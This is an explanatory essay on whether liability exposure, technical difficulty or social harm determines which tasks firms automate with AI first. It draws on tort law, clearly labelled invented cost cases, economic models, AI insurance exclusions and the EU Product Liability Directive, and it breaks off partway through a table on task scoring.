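# How liability exposure affects which tasks are automated first, and whether that order is safe

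## Liability, difficulty and harm as explanations of what is automated first

Firms hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) one task at a time, and the easiest tasks do not always go first. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) explains that software there can draft a company's accounts, but only a human chartered accountant can certify them, because the liability for a wrong certificate is severe. The order of automation is the sequence in which tasks move from being done by a machine under human supervision to being done by a machine alone. This order might depend on how hard a task is, how much a firm could lose in court if the machine errs, or how much damage an error does to everybody affected. Which of these factors dominates matters for safety, because firms that start with low-harm tasks can learn from mistakes that do little damage, while those that start where nobody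 can sue may be leaving the people they harm to bear the loss.

### Tasks, assistance and automation

Economists usually study automation by task rather than by job, because a job combines activities that machines do well with activities they do badly. For example, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, according to a March 2026 labour market study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The choice of unit greatly changes the estimated risk. Frey and Osborne had experts score 702 American occupations whole, and their headline estimate put 47% at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn assessed tasks instead and put the figure at between 9 and 14% across the OECD countries, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts. Tasks also suit a legal question, since a plaintiff sues over a particular act, such as one prescription or one set of accounts.

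Repeat prescriptions illustrate the difference between assistance and automation. When a patient who has taken the same tablet for years asks for more, the doctor can read the file and write the renewal alone. With assistance, software reads the file, checks for drug interactions and prepares the order, and the doctor approves it and remains answerable for it. That approval is human sign-off. With automation, the order reaches the pharmacy before any person has looked at it. Someone may still inspect a sample of orders after the patients have received their tablets.

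Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, make the same distinction between steps within a workflow. A step is "augmented" if a human verifies its output and "automated" if nobody does. In their example, a data scientist asks an AI for a report. The AI fetches the data and runs the analysis unchecked, and the data scientist reads only the finished draft. Those two steps are automated, but the report as a whole is still assisted work because a person checks it before anyone relies on it.

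### The legal concepts

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means a duty to pay for it. Some liability comes from contracts, and much of the rest comes from tort, the law of civil wrongs, which lets victims claim against people they had no agreement with. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a chapter on the economics of tort law and AI, say that tort has two purposes, to deter people from injuring others and to compensate the injured. A firm's liability exposure is what it can expect to pay in damages, defence costs and insurance if a task goes wrong.

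Most tort claims require the victim to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken and that this failure caused the harm. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care partly by looking at industry standards and published research, according to Interface's policy brief on AI agents, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). A new kind of system may have no settled practice to compare against, and the law firm Burges Salmon observes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts so far. Firms are therefore mostly acting on guesses about their liability exposure.

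Under strict liability, people must pay for harm even if they were careful. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives the example of a dog owner who must pay when the dog slips through a well-built fence and damages the neighbour's car. He describes how American courts extended the idea to manufacturers in the mid-twentieth century. Strict product liability is now less strict than its name suggests, because since 1998 the main American guidance for judges has weighed a design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to negligence. In England the rule covers death, personal injury and damage to private property from defective products. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, Lavy, Munden and colleagues consider that the rule probably matters for AI only inside physical goods. They give this view in a legal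 statement drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that explains how existing law applies to new technology.

Professional malpractice is negligence by a doctor, lawyer, accountant or other skilled person, whom courts compare with a competent member of the same profession. According to the same English statement, professionals could be liable for using an unsuitable AI model or failing to check its output, and also for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

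Contracts can shift or cap much of this liability between the parties. Software companies sell their products as-is and disclaim liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate. Ball, in the second Hyperdimensional essay, calls this arrangement software's "liability wall". But a disclaimer binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not protect a company against claims from bystanders.

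A careless firm often owes nothing in tort for pure financial loss, which is loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. For example, a contractor who cuts a power cable does not usually have to pay a nearby factory for a day's lost production. The main exception is when the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, as an adviser does towards a client. Mistakes in much office work can cause only pure financial loss. Interface gives the example of earnings lost through a missed job opportunity.

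A judgment-proof firm cannot pay the full damages it could owe, so the threat of them does not fully deter it, and claimants may sue somebody else instead. Vitek, a leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 while facing many lawsuits. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but Galasso and Luo report that this took ten years and cost over $40 million, although DuPont's revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

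### Three explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is technical difficulty. It predicts that tasks are automated once a system can be built to perform them as reliably as a competent person, regardless of the law. Anthropic's data give this some support. Of the tasks for which people used Claude, 97% fell into categories that earlier researchers had rated feasible for a language model. But many feasible tasks see little or no use. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use covered 33%. Anthropic had never observed Claude authorising drug refills, although that task had the top feasibility rating. The company suggests several reasons for such gaps, including weak models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks, so the whole gap can't be attributed to liability.

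If liability exposure determines the order of automation, then among tasks of similar difficulty, those with low expected liability costs will be automated first. In tasks with high expected liability costs, AI will only assist a person, who will still sign off on the work. A change in the law, or a developer's offer to cover the losses of the deployer (the company or professional using the system), should then change when a task is automated, even if the technology stays the same. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took roughly this view in an interview that Ball quotes: "you cannot deploy these intelligences unless and until there's someone indemnifying it".

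The third candidate is social harm, which is all the damage a failure causes, whether or not anyone can recover it in court. Managers, professionals, regulators and customers may hold back from dangerous uses for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. If they do, the tasks whose failure would do the most harm are automated last, even where no victim could sue. Of the three explanations, only this one would make the order safe more or less by itself.

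Liability, difficulty and harm usually rise and fall together, so they are hard to separate as explanations. Serious injuries bring serious lawsuits, and they also raise the standard of reliability that a machine has to meet. All three explanations predict that spell-checking is automated early and robot surgery without a surgeon late, so neither example helps to decide between them.

Studies that score "risk" as a single quantity mix liability with harm. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had language models rate 2,087 work activities on a scale where 1 means minor inefficiency, 4 means severe litigation risk and 5 means physical injury or death. They then capped their automation index at 0.3 for activities that scored 4 and at zero for those that scored 5. Because they chose these caps rather than measuring them, their conclusion that risk bounds automation largely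 follows from their own assumption. They also compared human raters on the activities where the language models disagreed most. Technologists gave an average risk score of 2.69, and specialists in law, ethics and management gave 2.86. This fits the idea that people who answer for errors see more risk in the same task, but the difference is small and comes from only 31 people.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) separates difficulty from other barriers more cleanly by having a language model score each task twice. The first score assumes there are no cost, regulatory or organisational barriers. The second is adjusted downwards for licensing, liability rules, privacy law and the typical employer's computer systems, so it still combines liability with unrelated obstacles such as old software.

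A real test needs cases where the explanations disagree:

| Case | If difficulty governs | If liability governs | If social harm governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do the task well; errors do little damage but bring costly claims | Early | Late | Early |
| Machines do the task well; errors do great damage but victims can rarely recover | Early | Early | Late |
| The law changes; the machine and the danger stay the same | No change | The task moves | No change |

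Better machines are no help here, because a system that makes fewer errors also brings fewer lawsuits and does less harm.

Utah came close to the third case in January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, the developer of an AI system that renews prescriptions, if the company followed a contract with safety and privacy terms (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself (Fortune, 2026). The state's promise removed a licensing barrier but did not affect patients' claims for damages, so the episode is better evidence that law in general holds back automation than that liability exposure does.

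### What counts as evidence of order

Researchers can establish the order in which tasks are automated using the date of each task's first unsupervised commercial use and the share of the work that machines do unsupervised.

Prescription renewal is automated from the day a patient first receives a renewal that no doctor has seen, and launch announcements are a poor guide to that date. Utah presented Doctronic's system as autonomous in January 2026, but in July *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every refill order. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* still described doctors as involved in the process. Under the plan Fortune described, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, after which the AI handles that category alone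 and the company samples 10% of cases. Each category could therefore be automated on a different date.

The date when unsupervised use begins can also mislead if such use then stays tiny, so the share of work done unsupervised matters too. Published figures rarely show that share separately. Anthropic's measure of coverage gives automated use full weight and assisted use half weight, so its figure of 75% for computer programmers is not the share of programming that nobody checks. Formal sign-off can overstate how much supervision takes place, since a doctor in charge may approve nearly everything a machine recommends. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability rules in health care, notes that following the machine's recommendation looks like the legally safer option for the person in charge.

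### Two views of liability

Some people consider liability useful because a firm that has to pay for the harm it causes will count that harm among its costs, and will either make the system safer or leave the task to people. Ball recounts that the American judges and scholars who expanded product liability hoped to start a "race to the top" on safety in this way. A reader commenting on Ball's second essay argues that when a careless developer injures a stranger, one of the two must bear the loss, and the developer could more easily have prevented it.

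People in this camp disagree about how much liability to impose. An essay in Noema argues for strict liability for the most advanced systems, by analogy with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue considers enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the harms of its activity regardless of fault. He argues that it can deter better than a negligence rule under three conditions, but reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule for general-purpose models because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders.

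Ball claims that innovation gathers where liability happens to be light. Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and internet platforms all had legal waivers, and software had its own protection from liability. Ball also sees retreat where liability grew. Many vaccine companies closed or left the American market, and malpractice insurance rates rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. These examples are suggestive, but the protected technologies are all successes. Legislators may grant waivers to technologies that already look valuable, and the list leaves out industries that kept innovating while exposed to lawsuits. Ball does not want developers to escape liability entirely, doubts that software's protection should continue for AI, and sketches a system in which contracts would share out the risk.

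Galasso and Luo give a reason to doubt that liability simply slows new technology down. In their model a technology earns a firm $b$ and injures someone with probability $r$, and an injury costs the firm $H$ in expected legal costs, so its profit is $b - rH$. The firm decides how hard to work on replacing its old technology $O$ with a new one, $N$. If a probability $x$ of success costs $x^2/2$ in research, the best choice is

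$$x^* = (b_N - b_O) + (r_O - r_N)H.$$

Raising $H$ makes a firm less likely to adopt the new technology if it is more dangerous than the old one, and more likely if it is safer. $H$ rarely changes the firm's decision when the new technology is far more profitable, and matters most when its profit advantage is modest.

The evidence that Galasso and Luo review is also mixed. Viscusi and Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs in the early 1980s spent more on research, except when those costs were very high. In states that capped malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering, patenting of medical devices fell by 15% on average, apparently because doctors with less to fear wanted fewer devices that reduce risk. The Vitek affair suggests that liability can also discourage innovation. Suppliers of raw materials withdrew from the implant market,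 implant patents fell substantially compared with those for other medical devices, and in 1998 Congress exempted such suppliers from most liability.

All of this concerns research spending and patents rather than automation. The model assumes that the same firm pays $H$ before and after the change, but when a machine replaces a professional's judgment, the payer often changes too. *Explainability matters* expects unsupervised decisions to widen the manufacturer's liability. A developer that never paid for doctors' mistakes has no $r_O H$ term in its calculation but may have to pay for its machine's mistakes, so even a machine that errs less than the doctor could be a new cost to it. A hospital that already pays for its doctors' errors would still save money if the machine made fewer.

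The case for liability as a price also depends on firms paying roughly in proportion to the harm they do, which doesn't always happen. DuPont paid $40 million over injuries for which no court held it responsible, while a firm whose carelessness with its software costs thousands of strangers money may owe them nothing.

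## Estimating what liability adds to the cost of automating a task

Liability can stop a firm from automating a task only if it would cost the firm more than automation would save. Checking whether this is happening means estimating both amounts, and the saving is usually the easier of the two. The cost of liability depends on who would pay after a failure, which is often legally unsettled, and on what the firm already pays when its staff make the same mistake.

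### Finding out who would pay

Suppose a clinic is considering software that reads X-rays with no doctor checking the result. Its estimate should start with a list of everyone who might bear the cost of a missed tumour: the clinic itself as deployer, the staff member who runs the software, the developer, any insurers, and the patient, who bears whatever the others don't pay.

The next step is to find the rule or contract that divides the loss. Negligence and malpractice law govern the patient's claim against the clinic and its staff, and product liability law governs a claim against the developer. The clinic and the developer usually divide the loss between themselves by contract. The contract can leave the loss with the customer, as JPMorgan does with its AI agent according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), or commit the developer to covering it. Neither arrangement binds the patient, who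 can still sue both companies.

The clinic can then estimate each party's share of the loss. Some failures lead to no claim, some claims fail and some defendants cannot pay, so a share is an average over all failures rather than the likely result of one lawsuit. The shares must add up to 100%, so if the clinic expects to pay 20% and the developer 30%, patients bear the other half. Many legal systems also let a victim collect the whole sum from any one liable party, so a rich defendant should raise its estimate of its own share if the others might go bankrupt.

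The last step is to calculate what liability costs the clinic by multiplying its share by the damage per failure and the failure rate, then adding the cost of insurance and lawyers.

### The decision rule

A firm that cares only about money automates a task when

$$S > s_A\,p_A\,D - s_H\,p_H\,D + I.$$

Here $S$ is what the firm saves each time the machine does the task, before liability. The machine fails with probability $p_A$ and a human with probability $p_H$. $D$ is the damages a victim could legally recover after a failure. The firm bears a share $s_A$ of $D$ when the machine is at fault and $s_H$ when the human is. $I$ is the added cost of insurance and legal defence. If the firm insures, $I$ should include only the part of the premium that exceeds expected damages, since the first term already counts them.

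The rule subtracts the middle term because a firm that replaces a person with a machine no longer pays for the person's errors.

To find out whether society gains, replace $D$ with the full harm $H$, including harm that no court would compensate, and set both shares to 1:

$$S > p_A H - p_H H + I.$$

The firm's calculation and society's give different answers when the firm's shares are far from 1, when they differ between machine and human, or when much of the harm is unrecoverable. Both calculations assume that a failure does the same damage whether a machine or a person caused it. If machines fail in stranger or more serious ways than people do, both calculations need separate damage figures for machines and people.

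Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a related but more general rule. In their model, an organisation gives a task to an AI system when the system's risk-adjusted cost is lower than a person's. The AI's cost includes a share of its development spending, which shrinks as the organisation uses it more often, and its risk has separate components for reliability, compliance and reputation. Because total cost rises in proportion to the share of the work each party does, the cheapest choice for a single task is normally to give all of it to either the person or the AI. A small change in estimated liability can therefore move a whole task from one to the other. Splitting the task is the cheapest choice only if the costs are equal or if something, such as a rule requiring human involvement, prevents full automation. The organisation still has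 to estimate the risks and supply those figures to the model.

### Two invented cases

The figures below are invented. Both cases assume that insurance and defence add no cost ($I = 0$) and that victims could in principle recover all the harm ($D = H$).

| | Scan reading (invented) | Shared software change (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per task | $30 | $40 |
| Machine's failure rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |
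| Human's failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm per failure | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm's share if the machine fails | 100% | 1% |
| Firm's share if the human fails | 0% | 1% |
| Liability added by automating | $100 | $1 |
| Firm's gain from automating | −$70 | $39 |
| Society's gain from automating | $130 | −$60 |

In the scan case, the clinic currently sends its X-rays to independent radiologists who are liable for their own mistakes, so the clinic doesn't pay for them. The software makes half as many errors, but the clinic would have to pay for all of them, at an expected cost of $100 a scan. It therefore declines to automate, and society loses both the $30 saving and the $100 reduction in expected harm.

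The second firm maintains software that thousands of other businesses rely on, and is deciding whether to let an AI system change it without a programmer's review. The AI makes twice as many damaging errors as the programmer, and the extra errors cause $100 in total losses per change. Because the licence disclaims nearly all liability, the firm expects to pay only 1% of the losses, or $1 per change, so it lets the AI make changes without review.

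An analyst can test each decision by calculating how wrong the shares would have to be to reverse it. The clinic would automate if it expected to bear less than 30% of the harm from machine errors, which could plausibly happen after a court ruling or under a new contract. The software firm would hold back only if its share rose above 40%, forty times the present figure. An analyst who is unsure of the exact shares can still be fairly confident that the software firm would automate.

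The scan case also assumes that the radiologists' fees don't reflect the cost of their mistakes. If they paid $200 a scan in malpractice premiums and passed it all on to the clinic, replacing them would save $230 rather than $30, and the clinic would automate after all.

Real firms can also use software to assist workers instead of replacing them. Suppose the clinic could save $10 a scan by having the software draft each reading for the outside radiologist, who signs it and remains liable. The clinic would do better than under the present arrangement and would avoid the $70 loss from automating, so liability pushes it towards human sign-off. The loss to society then depends on how often assisted readings fail. If they fail as rarely as automated ones, society gains $110 a scan from assistance, $20 less than from automation.

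### What formal models add

The rule treats failure rates as fixed, but they depend partly on who is liable, since liability affects both how accurate developers make their systems and how carefully professionals check the output. Economists have built several models of this interaction.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses an AI system's accuracy and price, and a user who decides whether to buy it and how much thought to put into each decision. If the user judges the system's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make the user pay for all the harm. A user who has to pay for errors won't pay much for an error-prone system, so the manufacturer bears the cost of liability through a lower price.

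A developer's promise to cover losses changes a customer's decision about automating only if the developer expects fewer failures than the customer does, can carry the risk more cheaply, or is willing to lose money to win customers. Without one of these conditions, a developer that took over the clinic's liability in the scan case would expect to pay $100 a scan and would want to charge for it, and the clinic's $30 saving would disappear.

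Full user liability is no longer ideal when users trust the machine too much, because the manufacturer can exploit their mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy, and users put in too little thought. Giving the manufacturer part of the liability, though not necessarily all of it, can help with both problems. In an earlier version of the model, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, found that users who bear none of the harm stop exercising judgment altogether, and that a negligence rule requiring a minimum quality of algorithm generally gave the best result. These models assume that both parties can pay. As Obidzinski and Oytana recount, Hay and Spier showed in 2005 that when users can't, it may be best to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

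A third model covers machines that return control to a person in situations the machine cannot handle, as some self-driving cars do. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, give the example of a manufacturer that can build a system with low or high autonomy. Each human intervention takes the user 40 units of effort, and people who rarely have to intervene are worse at it.

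| Autonomy | Chance that the user must intervene | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total social cost | Maker's profit if users are liable | Maker's profit if it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

High autonomy is best for society, but a manufacturer that does not pay for harm earns more from the low-autonomy system. Making it liable reverses its preference, because the harm happens when people intervene and the high-autonomy system needs them to intervene less often. So liability can push a developer towards fuller automation. But here it also leads the manufacturer to price out the quarter of buyers who do not realise how dangerous their own inattention is and will pay only a low price. Its profit is slightly higher without them, at 2 instead of 1. If development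 costs were somewhat higher, the liable manufacturer would not build the system at all.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who consults an AI system that sometimes makes things up, then chooses between a safe and a risky course of action. The expert can put effort into checking the system's answer. If the expert is liable for harm, they choose and check as they should, but the developer has too little reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests more and the expert checks less. Making the expert liable is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to checking that matters. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, it is better to make the developer liable.

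De Chiara and colleagues disagree with Obidzinski and Oytana's starting point mainly over what buyers can see. If buyers cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, the developer cannot charge more for it, so holding users liable no longer gives the developer a market incentive to invest.

In the model, the best way for the law to divide the loss may change at about the time when human sign-off stops being useful, so a share that the clinic worked out from cases about assisted reading could be a poor guide to unsupervised reading. An improvement in the technology can also lead experts in the model to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Making developers liable can also reduce the use of AI, because experts who know they will not bother to check may fear for their reputations. De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which experts escape liability only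 if they supervised the system, but courts would need to be able to tell whether they had. These results are theoretical, and none of the models estimates how accurate real systems would have to be before the best rule changed.

The same model could explain why Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. Such a promise attracts customers and also gives the developer a reason to avoid infringement.

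### How insurers are responding

An insurer willing to cover the risk can turn an uncertain liability into a known annual cost. Until recently, most insurers covered AI risks without mentioning AI in their policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies covered losses involving AI because they did not exclude them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI".

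That is changing in the United States. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard wording for many American policies, has new optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business for injuring people or damaging their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes wrongs such as defamation. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

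Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. The exclusions apply to general liability, umbrella and small-business policies, and to errors and omissions insurance, which pays for mistakes in professional services. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were still spreading through general liability and professional policies.

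These numbers show that insurers want the option of excluding AI, but they don't measure how many customers have lost cover. One insurer may account for records in many states, and an insurer that has filed a clause does not have to add it to every policy. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the clauses, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick adds that insurers can also reduce cover less visibly, by changing definitions or adding questions to application forms.

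Lyons gives a good reason for insurers' caution. A faulty AI inspection system on a production line can pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, so one mistake produces thousands of claims at once. Suppose the clinic reads 10,000 scans a year and expects five failures, costing $1 million. If failures are independent, most years will be fairly close to that. But the same average could come from a 1% chance each year of a bad software update that misreads 500 scans, costing $100 million. An insurer has to hold far more money in reserve for the second pattern.

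An uninsured clinic that owned only $10 million would be judgment-proof in the disastrous year, so its expected payment would fall from $100 a scan to $10 and it would automate. That is a good decision here because the machine is safer than the radiologists, but the same calculation would also lead the clinic to adopt a machine that was more dangerous than they were.

The exclusions give firms little reason to keep a person in charge. The broadest form excludes any claim arising out of generative AI. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Having a person review the estimate would not obviously restore cover. The exclusion therefore raises the cost of using AI to assist workers as well as to automate tasks, and may do more to discourage firms from using AI, or from admitting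 that they do, than to preserve human sign-off.

Replacement cover for generative AI is scarce. When ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes reports that generative AI has no "admitted" replacement, meaning a standard product from an insurer licensed in the state. Some individual arrangements exist, such as the malpractice policy that covers Doctronic's prescription system. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), existing cyber or property insurance may also still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, and directors' insurance may cover claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

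Insurers may eventually choose to charge for the risk rather than exclude it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly, but told Jergler that competition could lead some to offer cover for an additional premium. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". For now, a firm should check whether its own policy excludes AI before it assigns any share of the loss to an insurer.

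### The European Union's new rules

European law is about to increase the developer's share of some losses. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies first put on the EU market or into service from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

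Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim only has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. This is hard to prove for complex software, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof to the company. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires. It must also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

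Several provisions affect the shares in the decision rule. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, so the disclaimers that protect software companies elsewhere do not work here. While it controls the software, it also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to provide safety updates. Its liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else was also at fault. If a doctor carelessly approves a bad reading from defective software, the developer still owes the patient the full amount, although national law may let it recover part of it from the doctor. Selling a system as an assistant therefore gives a developer less protection than it might expect.

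A clinic that only uses the software is not a manufacturer and is subject only to ordinary national law. It becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the system, or substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control and then puts it into service.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover pure financial loss or damage to property used only for professional purposes. In the invented cases, a patient with a missed tumour could have a claim against the developer, but the businesses that lose money after a bad software change would have no claim under the directive. The new law therefore makes it more expensive to automate tasks that can injure people, but barely changes the cost of automating much office and financial work.

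National governments have to write the directive into their own law, because a directive binds governments and victims generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Many governments are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve of the 27 member states had draft laws and five showed no public sign of progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

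Products already on the market stay under the old rules. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later modification or update may bring them under the new ones, so developers who keep updating their systems may not stay under the old rules for long.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have introduced a presumption of fault against AI operators for a broad range of damage, and so would have affected deployers that the product rules don't cover. The proposal had not been revived by October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return and the centre-right said that existing regulation was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies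 clash over AI liability rules*, reports that one Green member wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI too. That would fill a probable gap, because the product directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it never put its product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm during testing.

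### Where estimates go wrong

Some of the inputs depend on legal questions that no court has answered. Even under Europe's common directive, national rules can differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland's and Sweden's proposals use less demanding wording for when a victim's difficulty in proving a claim triggers a presumption, and that judges may have to decide whether this is allowed. Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany keeps it. A single best guess doesn't show this uncertainty. If the clinic's lawyers think a court is equally likely to make it pay everything or nothing, its expected share is 50%, which is above the break-even share of 30%, so it declines to automate. But its actual liability will be either $100 a scan or zero, and a single ruling could reverse the decision.

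The failure rate is also hard to establish for a new system. After 1,000 scans without a failure, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the software fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, the expected liability would be $600 a scan, six times the figure in the example. To be equally confident that the rate is below the assumed 0.05%, the clinic would need about 6,000 scans in a row without a failure, and software with a true failure rate of 0.05% would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many scans. A missed tumour may also take years to be discovered. Insurers face the same problem, which is one reason they may charge more than the true risk justifies or refuse to quote.

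Perhaps the most misleading error is to count the machine's liability but ignore what people's mistakes cost. If the clinic employed its own radiologists and paid for all their errors, it would already bear $200 a scan. Automation would halve that, and the clinic would gain the full $130 that society gains. Liability would then be a reason to automate, even though the machine and the law were the same as before.

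Even an employer may not pay the full cost of human error, because under negligence law it pays only when its staff were careless. Suppose that only a quarter of the radiologists' misses were careless, but the clinic had to pay for every miss by the software. Switching to the software would save the clinic $50 in liability for human errors and add $100 for software errors, so it would again reject the software even though it is safer.

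## Separating the effect of liability from other causes of delay

A firm may keep people on a task a machine could do because it fears lawsuits, the machine fails too often, the savings wouldn't cover the cost of new software, a statute reserves the task for licence holders, or the staff prefer their old routine. The result looks the same in every case, so to test whether liability is the cause, an analyst needs a comparison in which liability exposure differs and the other causes don't.

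Suppose the invented clinic, which buys its scan readings from independent radiologists, has a nearby competitor that employs its own radiologists and pays for all their errors. Both could buy the same software for the same kind of patient under the same licensing rules, but the clinic would lose $70 a scan by automating, while the competitor would gain $130. If only the competitor automates, liability is a good explanation. If neither does, the cause is probably something they share, such as unreliable software.

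Even this comparison could mislead, because the competitor may be a larger business with better computer systems and automate sooner for that reason. Observing both clinics before and after a change in the law would be more reliable. Such changes are rare, so most of the evidence about AI is weaker and consists of the reasons people give and the scores researchers assign to tasks.

### Asking people why they hold back

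Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in the United States: six from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. They sorted the answers into four groups: the professional's background, their opinion of the AI, the consequences for them, and the consequences for everyone else. Legal liability is only part of the third group, which also includes damage to reputation or career and changes to workload.

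Some participants cared about liability. One from medicine did not want an algorithm's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". Some AI vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but a participant from law pointed out that the lawyer still answers to the client.

The differences between professions are more informative than these remarks. Nine participants from journalism, law and the public sector mentioned AI tools that search and organise large document collections. Doctors could use similar tools to read through patients' histories, but participants from medicine said this seldom happens. Fear of liability doesn't explain the difference well, because a lawyer who overlooks a crucial document or exposes a client's secrets can also face serious legal trouble. The interviews suggest other reasons. Lawyers have always had to sift documents before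 a trial, and clients who pay by the hour benefit when the work goes faster. Doctors already have well-tested resources, such as standard risk scores, and doubted that the new tools added much.

Yu and colleagues also looked at AI that adapts a message to its audience, for example by translating it or removing jargon. The pattern of use was different here. Participants from medicine, journalism and the public sector described using such tools, but those from law did not. The professions differed little in what a user stood to lose, so liability is again a poor explanation of this difference.

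Two lawyers are too few to establish how lawyers behave. Yu and colleagues also recruited participants partly through collaborators and partly from people who had published on AI in their field, so the group probably has stronger opinions than most of their peers. And the study covers only whether professionals use AI for assistance. A doctor who happily consults a system might still refuse to let it act alone.

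Business surveys reach many more firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, includes unclear legal consequences among the reasons a firm can give for not using AI. But a manager might choose that answer because of damages, privacy fines or copyright, and the choice has no consequences for the firm. If the same manager also reports a shortage of skilled staff, the survey can't show which problem the firm would have to solve before it automated anything. It would be better to describe one specific task and ask managers whether their firm would stop checking the machine's work if the supplier agreed to pay all damages. A second, randomly chosen group of firms could get the same question with a lower price instead of the promise to pay. Comparing the two groups' answers would show which offer matters more, at least in what managers say they would do.

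### Scoring tasks one at a time

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) try to measure the barriers directly in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*. They divide the work of 923 American occupations into 23,850 small pieces and score each piece on three separate scales.

| Score | Cognitive complexity | Deployment difficulty | Regulatory restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Entirely digital | None |
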